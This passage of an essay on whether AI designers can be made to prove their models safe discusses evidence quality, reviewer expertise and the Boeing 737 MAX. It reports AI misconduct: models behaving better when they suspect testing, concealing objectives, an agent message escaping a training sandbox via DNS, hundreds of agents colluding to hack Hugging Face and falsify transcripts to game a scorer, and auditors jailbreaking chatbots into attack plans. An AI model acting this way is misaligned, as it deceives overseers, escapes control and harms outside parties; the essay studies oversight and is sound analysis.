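Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident that the model could not help much, 90% confident in the filters and 90% confident that nobody can get round them by stealing the weights. The second line of argument needs both the filters and the security, so if these fail independently, it holds with a probability of 81%. If the two lines of argument also fail independently, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − (0.2 × 0.19), or about 96%, so together they would pass a 95% standard that neither would pass alone.

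The two lines may share a weakness, however. If the same specialists wrote the exam questions and the list of topics for the filters to block, the exam would not test for any route to a weapon that they overlooked, and the filters would not block it. In the worst case, the two lines always fail together, and the reviewer should be only 81% confident. Reviewers of a safety case therefore spend much of their effort looking for causes that could break several steps at once.

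The first argument also works only until the model gains the dangerous ability. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger protections around its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model, given suitable tools, could find and exploit new flaws in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. Once a model has a dangerous ability, its designer has to argue either that the safeguards work or that the model will not use the ability to do harm. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to give reliable assurance of that kind for much more dangerous systems.

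### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

Capability tests, in which testers give a model questions or tasks and score the results, are the easiest evidence to gather and often take only a few hours. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure proves only that it did not do it that time, with those instructions and tools. Users have often found abilities in a model that its designer missed. This makes it hard for a designer to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, because that case depends entirely on the model failing tests.

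Trials with human users measure something closer to the harm itself. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic material. Some could use mid-2025 AI models, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

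A designer could cite that result in the small case above, but it would not be conclusive. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The estimate is below the designer's limit of two, but the top of the range is above it. Small gains can also compound. Someone who is 1.4 times as likely to get through each of five independent steps is more than five times as likely to get through them all. The trial showed no sign of compounding, but so few people finished in either group that it could hardly have detected it. Designers have also released much more capable models since then, and a trial that takes months will usually have tested an older model than the one on sale.

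Researchers can also study a model's internal workings. They look for patterns in its calculations that correspond to ideas such as deception, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see how the model's behaviour changes. In principle this is better evidence than any trial, because someone who knew why a model behaved well could predict what it would do in untested situations. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried a version of this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

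The experiment is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find. A designer examining its own model doesn't know whether it has a hidden goal, and if the designer finds nothing, the tools may have missed it. For now, a good human trial is often more dependable than a study of the model's internals, though such studies could eventually reveal more.

Mathematical proof is the strongest evidence a designer can offer. In formal verification, someone states a property precisely, and a proof shows in small logical steps that the code has it. A separate program checks every step. This work used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software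 libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse), sometimes after fixing bugs in them.

One of the new proofs concerns a library for RISC-V chips. It shows that single-threaded (one task at a time) test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof covers every such input, whereas a tester could try a billion and still miss one that causes a crash. The proof does not cover larger inputs, other kinds of programs or other kinds of mistakes, such as giving the wrong answer.

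Proofs of this kind do not extend to the open-ended behaviour of a frontier model, mainly because nobody can state precisely the property to be proved. Unlike "never crashes with a memory error", "never helps anyone make a weapon" has no exact mathematical meaning, since whether a paragraph about growing bacteria is helpful depends on who reads it and what that person already knows. Proof is also harder because a frontier model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, whereas programmers divide ordinary software into parts with separate jobs, which a proof can deal with one by one. Researchers have proved narrow facts about much smaller networks, for instance that slight changes to a particular picture will not change the label a network gives it.

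A designer could still prove a good deal about the ordinary software around a model, such as the sandbox, the closed environment that keeps the model off the internet, but a proof covers only what its author thought to include. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an OpenAI research model got a message out of its training environment on 20 September 2026 through a badly configured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses. Even a flawless proof about the sandbox program would not have prevented this if it had left out the DNS settings.

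### Designers who do not understand their own models

The hardest objection to Hibbard's argument is that designers do not know how a model will behave in new situations either. His incentive addresses information asymmetry, the gap between what the designer knows and what the reviewer knows. If neither side knows how the model will behave, a rule about who has to explain it will not produce an explanation.

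*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) draws a similar distinction. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its method is a trade secret, but is simple enough that anyone with statistical training could assess it if the company disclosed it. Rost argues that disclosure is not an adequate remedy for frontier models, because some detect when people are evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and full access to the weights and training logs does not solve that problem. Rost offers this pattern as a hypothesis, based on only six systems of oversight and a single person's ratings.

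AI models can often recognise when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports how well models could tell tests from real use across 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily behave differently in one, but there is evidence that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. In about 13% of one set of test conversations, it remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with this suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. At least part of the model's good conduct in those tests apparently depended on its suspicion that it was being tested.

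If an AI model behaves better when it is being tested, the tests measure only how it behaves in tests, and the designer needs a separate argument that it behaves the same way elsewhere. Drug trials do not have this difficulty. Trials of lithium were informative even though nobody knew how the drug worked, because measuring a patient's kidney function does not improve it.

Anthropic has had to make that argument repeatedly. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) was "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on the later Claude Opus 4.6 claimed that the model could not undermine the company's assessment of it, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks. That reason weakens as models improve. By April 2026 the company was assessing a much stronger model, Claude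 Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not believe the model could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence, but reported that earlier versions of the model had, in rare cases, concealed what they were doing.

The company's current argument, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is longer and more careful. It defends eight claims about misalignment, the condition in which a model pursues aims its designer did not intend. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Monitors have seen little serious misconduct, but this is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden it. The third claim is that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and is still unknown to the company. Four weaker claims support it, drawing on earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the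 training of the present models, and tests of their behaviour. Several moderately good reasons can together make a very good one, as the two lines did in the biological weapons case, but only if they do not share a weakness. Anthropic names one possible shared weakness, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. That could affect both the tests of the present models and the reassuring record of the earlier ones.

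Anthropic repeated some of these doubts to investors when it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. In the filing, quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company said that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well their aims match its own "may decline as a result". It added that the models write a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company also said its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

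Companies list even unlikely dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not show that Anthropic expects the problem to get worse. Still, it is a striking warning to give potential investors. Hibbard expected designers to get better at explaining their systems as the pressure on them grew, but Anthropic, one of the most safety-conscious designers, has warned that it may get worse at measuring its systems' safety, which is what it most needs to explain.

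### Systems that no test could clear

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell (2024) made a more radical argument in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* about "long-term planning agents", systems that choose plans according to how well they expect each plan to serve a goal over a long period. An agent that learns by trying to maximise a reward has a reason to secure that reward permanently, and people who might withhold it are an obstacle. A sufficiently capable agent could therefore gain by taking control away from people whenever it had a real opportunity.

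A tester can check whether an agent would escape human control in two ways, and both are flawed. If the test gives the agent a real opportunity to escape, the test itself could be the disaster. If it does not, an agent clever enough to notice will behave well, and the tester learns nothing about what it would do with a real opportunity. More tests do not help, because each has one of these flaws. Cohen and his co-authors concluded that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should control the resources needed to build them. They accept that requiring proof of safety for these agents amounts to banning them.

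The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a mild example of the dangerous kind of test. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability when they got out. The company learned a great deal about the models, but Hugging Face was harmed in the process. The models were not trying to seize control from humanity and were far from the agents that Cohen and his co-authors had in mind.

The argument assumes that the agent has a long-term goal, understands its situation and can tell a real opportunity from a false one. A frontier model may only partly meet these conditions. Developers might also avoid the dilemma by testing weaker versions first, or by examining the model's internals, since the argument is about behavioural tests. Testing weaker versions relies on dangerous tendencies appearing gradually, and Anthropic's August report lists sudden changes in capabilities and tendencies among the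 possibilities that could undermine its conclusions. Examining internals requires tools that can reliably detect a goal nobody deliberately gave the model. Until researchers have such tools, the argument is a good reason to doubt that behavioural testing alone could ever show that the most capable planning agents are safe.

### Judging values without reading thoughts

Hibbard answered a version of this objection by arguing that people can predict what an AI will do from its values, without tracing its thoughts. People rely on the same idea with each other. An employer cannot read an accountant's mind, but trusts the accountant with the company's money based on beliefs about the accountant's character.

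The answer is partly right. Anthropic's claims about misalignment concern what its models are inclined to do, and the company does not claim to have traced every calculation. But the designers of frontier models cannot read a model's values from a part of its design, as Hibbard expected they could. They have to infer those values from behaviour and from internal patterns they only partly understand. An employer infers an accountant's character in the same way, but has long experience of human beings and references from people the accountant did not know were watching. Designers have had only a few years with each kind of model, and NDTV reports that Anthropic itself expects narrowly targeted bad behaviour, such as a hidden trigger planted by someone who tampered with the training data, to be "especially difficult to catch".

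### Putting a limit on the risk

Another reply is that designers can put an upper limit on a model's risk without fully understanding it. If someone makes *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. So if hired attackers make 10,000 independent attempts to get past the filters and every attempt fails, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of such attempts would succeed.

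The rule assumes that the test attempts are a fair sample of the real ones. But attackers look for a method that works and reuse it, so a method missing from the test could succeed every time. Even a success rate of 0.03% means 300 successes if people make a million attempts. Direct testing can never support a limit as strict as one in ten million per year, which Buhl and colleagues used as an illustration, because by the same rule it would take 30 million years of operation without a disaster.

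The chance of a serious nuclear accident is too small to measure directly, so engineers calculate it from the measured failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies and a physical theory of how one failure leads to another. AI designers can measure how often a filter fails, but they have no comparable theory of what a model will do in a new situation. Tests can therefore set useful limits on how often common, well-defined failures occur, especially where the worst result is tolerable. The designer's estimate of the chance of a rare catastrophe depends mostly on judgement.

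### Whether demanding evidence produces it

Supporters of a burden of proof can also reply that the science of explaining models will develop if companies must explain a model before they can sell it, because they will then pay for the research. Without that requirement, a company will spend its money on making the next model better.

OpenAI's conduct since the summer of 2026 gives this reply some support. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity.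 Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained how the company combines training models to behave well with closed environments, filters and monitoring, so that one layer can catch what another misses. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before it is released to the public. 日本時事新聞 describes the safeguards and tests at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think that training a model to behave well is enough to prevent harm. It tests the closed environment by having its strongest models continually try to break out. A central system stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

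Before employees can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to evade restrictions and replays records of past programming sessions to see how it would have behaved. OpenAI also assesses how easily people monitoring the model could spot misconduct. Before public release, it runs more safety tests and automated attacks, and brings in outside testers for the most capable models.

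Some of these claims are as well supported as any in an ordinary engineering file. For example, anyone with access can issue a halt order and time the response. The figures also come from real incidents. In the DNS incident of 20 September, the monitoring system detected the message within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for another two and a half hours. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

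The safety argument gets weaker as the model gets closer to public release. During research, OpenAI can cite the barriers that contain the model and the controls that shut it off. Once staff are using the model, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so the argument depends more on the model behaving well, where the evidence is weakest. OpenAI also carries out these reviews itself, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board, and has not had to persuade a government. It has asked for a legal requirement closer to that. Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the law should require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place".

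Pressure to write things down has also given outsiders facts they would not otherwise have had. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical of Anthropic's periodic risk reports at first, but changed his mind after reading the August one. He wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company was revealing a lot of new information it did not have to disclose, some of it "rather alarming".

Westover, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks relying on safety cases now would be a mistake. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would then have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to approve. Westover expects companies to carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". The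 paper proposes that governments first restrict AI research, for example by forbidding companies to use their newest models for it, and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime.

Westover is right about the order of events. In medicine, the randomised trial came before the legal demand for proof, while AI companies are writing safety arguments before they have a method that could settle their most important claims. The companies' reports have become longer and franker, but the added length doesn't make them stronger demonstrations, as Anthropic's warning to investors shows. A stamp of approval is likely, though, only if reviewers treat the lack of a good method as a reason to be lenient. If designers bore a real burden of proof, reviewers would accept the claims that designers can demonstrate, such as how long it takes to stop a model or how often a filter fails against a stated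 set of attacks. They would treat the claim that a highly capable model has no dangerous aims as unproved, and the designer could then operate the model only in settings where it would be safe even if that claim were false.

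## Whether checking a safety argument takes less expertise than building the system

Hibbard expected officials to judge AI designs that the designers had explained to them, not to design the systems themselves. His answer therefore works only if judging a design takes less ability than producing one.

### What a referee can do

Mathematicians rely on proofs being easier to check than to find. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had gone unproved for more than 350 years. Nick Katz, one of the referees, spent the summer going through a long chapter line by line and emailed Wiles whenever a step was unclear. Wiles answered most of the questions quickly. In August Katz asked one that Wiles could not answer, because the argument had a gap. Wiles needed another year and the help of his former student Richard Taylor to get round it. Katz did not know how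 to repair the proof, but to find the gap he only had to notice that one line did not follow from the line before.

When Nick Katz refereed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Wiles's obligation to answer questions mattered as much as Katz's skill. A referee who finds a step unclear doesn't have to work out whether it is right, because the author must explain it or have the paper rejected. A safety reviewer with the same power can check much of a safety argument by asking "how do you know?" and refusing to move on without a clear answer.

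The story is less encouraging in other respects. Katz was a leading specialist in a closely related field. He had heard Wiles lecture on the same method earlier that year and had thought it worked. He found the gap only when it became his job to check every line.

Safety arguments are also harder to check than proofs. A referee who has confirmed that every line of a proof follows knows the theorem is true, but a reviewer who has checked every line of a safety case must still ask what its author left out. Once somebody finds a flaw, it is easy to demonstrate, since anyone can watch a filter let a forbidden request through, but no such demonstration can show that a system has no flaws. A reviewer who rejects a design can therefore often point to the reason, while one who approves it is trusting that the search for flaws was good enough. Searching well takes much more knowledge than recognising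 a flaw that somebody else has found.

The designer also chooses what to show. Suppose a model fails a certain test half the time, and the designer runs the test ten times. The chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or 99.9%. If the designer submits only a run that the model passed, even a highly skilled reviewer will learn almost nothing from it. A reviewer who sees all ten results only needs to count the failures. A rule that makes designers report every run therefore reduces this information asymmetry more than hiring more skilled reviewers does. American law deals with a similar problem in medicine by requiring companies to register most trials publicly at about the time they begin, so that they cannot hide a trial that goes badly.

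### Two kinds of expertise

*Rethinking Expertise* (2007), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently with the people who do it. Collins acquired interactional expertise by spending decades among physicists who were looking for gravitational waves. In a test reported in 2006, specialists compared his written answers to questions about the field with a physicist's and could not reliably tell which were which, even though Collins could not have built a detector.

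Rost writes that AI governance now depends on interactional expertise and expects this expertise to become inadequate as systems learn to game their evaluations. It is enough for much of a reviewer's work. Someone who can follow the specialists can read a safety case, notice that a trial used last year's model, and ask why the designer thinks the result still holds. But that person may not be able to tell whether the testers got the model to perform at its best, because people mostly learn that skill by testing models themselves.

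A review office therefore needs some staff with contributory expertise in testing, who are good at making models fail. They don't need to be able to build a frontier model, and interactional expertise about how designers build one is enough. An FDA statistician who finds a mistake in a drug trial has probably never invented a drug, and a hacker who breaks into a bank's network may never have run a network.

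People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with specialists, and many of the specialists on frontier models work for the companies under review. A reviewer who learns the subject from them may also come to regard their usual practice as good practice.

### What outside checkers have found

A checker can find weaknesses in an AI system's safeguards without the designer's help. In spring 2026, staff of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan an attack. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, all four did, each in less than 12 hours. Two produced information for a mass-casualty bombing, and the other two for attacks on the electrical grid. Each platform's safeguards responded, for example by refusing a request or suspending the account, but the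 auditors got round them with common techniques. The information was not new, but GAO judged that the platforms had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

GAO had no inside access and ran only one test on each platform. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO discussed more than 300 of the prompts with one of the companies, whose representatives said that a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals and a third a suggestion of something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO granted that this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but the auditors had still obtained what they wanted. All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests.

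GAO's auditors did not need to know how to build a chatbot, but they did need outside experts to confirm that the bombs would explode and that the attacks would affect the grid. Their result is convincing because they only had to find one failure per platform. GAO would have learned much less from four failed attempts, and a single test cannot show how often the safeguards fail.

Government testers can look for less obvious flaws when the designer cooperates. Anthropic gave public and unreleased models to CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's small AI testing centre, then called CAISI, along with documents on the models' known weaknesses and safeguards. teiss' *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* reports that the testers found more ways past the safeguards, which Anthropic then fixed.

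The UK's AI Security Institute had even more control over a test in which it gave models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models took 19 actions to try to hack outside parties, including creating fake online identities. The researchers could list these actions, but they could not say when the models had understood that the actions were real, or how far the models thought they were in a fictional scenario. A safety case about a model's aims would need that information.

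METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has come closest to the conversation between designer and reviewer that Hibbard imagined. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR assessed whether the model posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" of questions for the company. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its own measurements were not misleading. The checklist saved METR from having to discover everything itself, but that confidence depends on OpenAI having answered truthfully. METR also used AI to read the model's written reasoning, which revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. That year METR also reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report and accepted its main conclusion, but disagreed with parts of the reasoning.

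METR's most revealing check followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until about a week after the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a worried customer, whether its data was affected, and on 20 July it found evidence that its agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

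OpenAI then let in two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the private reasoning that the models write out as they work, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

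OpenAI had given the agents hacking puzzles, some of which were impossible by mistake, and had intended the agents to work in isolation. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any puzzle, though news reports commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, in case it checked how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR understood, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

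In six days, three outsiders who had not built the models reconstructed the motives behind a very complicated event. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says their assessment informed the company's own analysis.

OpenAI decided much of what the investigators could look at. It set the dates and the questions, and they could not examine whether its safeguards were effective or how training had produced the behaviour. They could not question the model behind about 95% of the activity, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which the company had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After complaining that this set was incomplete, they received a much larger one and were able to correct some of their mistakes. For instance, they had thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents'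 projects, but it was usually the name of an agent that directed much of the work.

METR also could not read everything itself, so it gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had done about 5% of the rogue activity. The model wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, invented some differences between two sets of transcripts and often sided with the agents it was studying. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident it would have caught them.

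Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, objected to the small team and narrow scope. One wrote that METR's access to future incidents depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill, and asked for "NTSB-level access", a reference to the US agency that investigates air crashes. METR had admitted that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again and that this had affected some decisions about the text, but it stood by its conclusions. The criticism is mainly about what the investigators could not examine, and a reviewer with legal powers could examine most of that without having more expertise than they did.

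### When the system is more capable than its overseers

A government could give reviewers full access to a system, and they might still not understand what they see. Rost divides the obstacles to oversight into six types and argues that disclosure removes only some of them. Disclosure works for a trade secret, such as the method behind COMPAS. It helps somewhat when there is too much to review, as with the more than 1,250 FDA-authorised AI medical devices, or when standards committees turn a legal word like "fairness" into technical specifications out of public view. Rost thinks disclosure is not enough when there is nothing physical to count, when a system changes its behaviour under evaluation, or when a company sets, runs and marks its own test.

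Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of legitimate government assume roughly comparable minds in those who govern and those they govern. Citizens can hold a central bank to account, for example, because they can follow its reasons or at least judge its record. Rost considers giving a superintelligent AI a limited governing role and finds that it would fail four of six requirements for legitimate authority, including that citizens can follow the reasons for decisions. In Hibbard's arrangement people oversee the machines instead, but it rests on the same assumption. Reviewers must be able to evaluate a system independently, and Rost expects them to lose that ability as the system's capabilities outgrow theirs.

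A less capable checker can sometimes check a more capable system, so the claim is too strong if it rules this out. A beginner at chess can confirm that a grandmaster has delivered checkmate. The program that checks a formal proof is far simpler than the mathematician or AI that wrote the proof. Rost acknowledges that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges without being able to design one. A regulator can also order a shutdown without understanding the machine.

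Rost's own comparison of existing oversight systems does not show that capability is the main problem either. The FDA's regulation of AI medical devices did best, with weaknesses on only one of the six requirements. Sentencing software is much simpler, but its oversight had weaknesses on three. Rost accepts that good institutions could explain the pattern as well as capability does.

The Hugging Face investigation is a harder test because the agents were trying to deceive. Disclosure still helped a great deal, since the investigators learned the agents' motives mostly by reading their reasoning. But the agents were also working on ways to falsify their own transcripts, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The false entries that METR found were all small experiments and easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning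 and collaboration*, adds that the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people and were instead trying to fool an automatic scorer. Investigators might have learned much less from agents that were hiding from them and were better at it.

Rost also offers a narrower version of the claim, which fits this evidence better. In this version, a system defeats disclosure through its ability to respond to oversight, and its raw capability matters less. An extremely powerful program for predicting protein shapes should remain easy to oversee, while a much weaker system that games its evaluations would not. If so, reviewers can oversee a frontier model without matching its abilities, provided they have records it cannot alter and tests it cannot recognise. Designers cannot yet promise either for their most capable models.

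### How many unsafe designs get through

Even good reviewers will make mistakes. Suppose designers submit 1,000 designs, of which 10% are unsafe. Reviewers catch 70% of the unsafe designs and wrongly reject 10% of the safe ones. They approve 30 unsafe designs and 810 safe ones, so about 3.6% of the approved designs are unsafe, well below the 10% without review.

Now suppose designers learn which arguments persuade the reviewers, and the catch rate falls to 30%. The reviewers approve 70 unsafe designs along with the same 810 safe ones, and the unsafe share rises to about 8%. The review has lost most of its benefit, but an outsider would hardly notice, because approvals have risen only from 840 to 880.

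| Situation | Unsafe designs approved | Safe designs approved | Share of approved designs that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Reviewers catch 70% | 30 | 810 | 3.6% |
| Reviewers catch 30% | 70 | 810 | 8.0% |
| Reviewers catch 30%, but only 5% of submitted designs are unsafe | 35 | 855 | 3.9% |
| Two independent reviews, each catching 70% | 9 | 729 | 1.2% |

The fourth row lends some support to Hibbard's position. Designers who know they must justify a design may fix or abandon some unsafe ones before submitting them. Halving the number of unsafe submissions offsets nearly all the harm from the drop in the catch rate. Much of the benefit of a burden of proof may therefore come before review begins.

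A second review helps even more, but if a design must pass both, the reviewers wrongly reject 171 safe designs instead of 90. The calculation assumes that the two reviews fail independently. If both teams read the same file and the designer has left a test out of it, the second team may add almost nothing.

Even in the ordinary case with a 70% catch rate, 90 of the 160 rejected designs are safe. More than half the companies that complain about a rejection would therefore be right, and an agency that hears many justified complaints will feel pressure to relax its standards.

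Nobody knows what share of the flaws in AI safety arguments reviewers catch, because a missed flaw goes unnoticed until something goes wrong. A regulator could estimate the share its own reviewers catch by mixing a few deliberately flawed safety cases with the real ones and counting how many the reviewers approve. In 2015, undercover US officials tested airport screeners in a similar way and got mock weapons or explosives past them in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked results. The experiment in which three of four teams found a model's hidden goal also used a planted flaw.

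### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows how a catch rate can fall even where the reviewers are competent and the law requires prior approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long used delegated review, in which a regulator lets the designer's own staff do part of the official checking. Certain Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, approve much of the company's work on the FAA's behalf. Delegation is attractive because Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone else does and the FAA could not afford to hire an equivalent staff.

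The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, was a new version of a 1960s design with larger engines in a different position. The engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push it down without any action by the pilots. The House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) explains that MCAS relied on one sensor measuring the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, although every MAX had two. Using only one went against long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement. In October 2018 and March 2019, a sensor failed and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people, as WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* recounts.

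Boeing first described MCAS to the FAA as a weaker system that would act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. The company made it much stronger and extended it to low speeds during flight testing in 2016. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they did not. The training officials had agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

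Boeing also knew that one of its own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a flight simulator. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four. Business Jet Traveler quotes the House investigators, who called it "inconceivable and inexcusable" that Boeing had withheld this result. Boeing had to persuade the FAA that the aircraft was safe, but the investigators conceded that no rule had required the company to share the result.

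The delegation made these gaps harder to notice. The investigators found several cases in which authorised representatives failed to pass on information that could have improved safety. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" and pressure to compete with Airbus among the report's five main factors. A representative who reported a problem to the FAA was creating difficulties for their own employer, which was in a hurry. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the investigators wrote that everyone at Boeing who worked on the MAX could see the schedule pressure.

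In 2019, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities concluded that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS, and were too little involved in the work, to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. Boeing's safety assessment had rated a mistaken MCAS activation as less than catastrophic. That rating helped determine how closely the FAA examined the system, which received less scrutiny than it should have.

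The inquiries disagreed about how much to blame delegation. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) condemned "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, and Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary had concluded in January 2020 that the certification system, including delegation, was effective overall. Commercial flying's long safety record under delegated review supports that view. But the inspector general and the international panel were not partisan, and both found that people with important decisions to make about MCAS had not understood it.

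The reviewers lacked information, not exceptional intelligence. Aviation engineers routinely ask what happens if a sensor fails, and a reviewer who knew the true strength of MCAS and the simulator result would have had good reason to press that question. In that respect, the MAX supports Hibbard's view that a reviewer can judge a design without being able to produce it. It also shows that the incentive he describes can have the opposite effect, because Boeing needed the FAA's approval and telling the agency's reviewers less made approval easier to get.

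After the first crash, the FAA had more information but still did not prevent a second. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency believed a warning to pilots would control the risk while Boeing worked on new software, so it let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash came three months later.

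The FAA could withhold approval before an aircraft entered service, a power that neither the EU's AI Office nor California's officials have over frontier models. A law Congress passed in December 2020 now requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. It also requires the FAA to approve the people who act on its behalf. An equivalent disclosure duty for AI designers would have to cover unfavourable test results and any change to a model after its safety assessment, because the FAA's key reviewers did not know about such results and changes for MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX.

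## Whether governments can hire and keep capable reviewers

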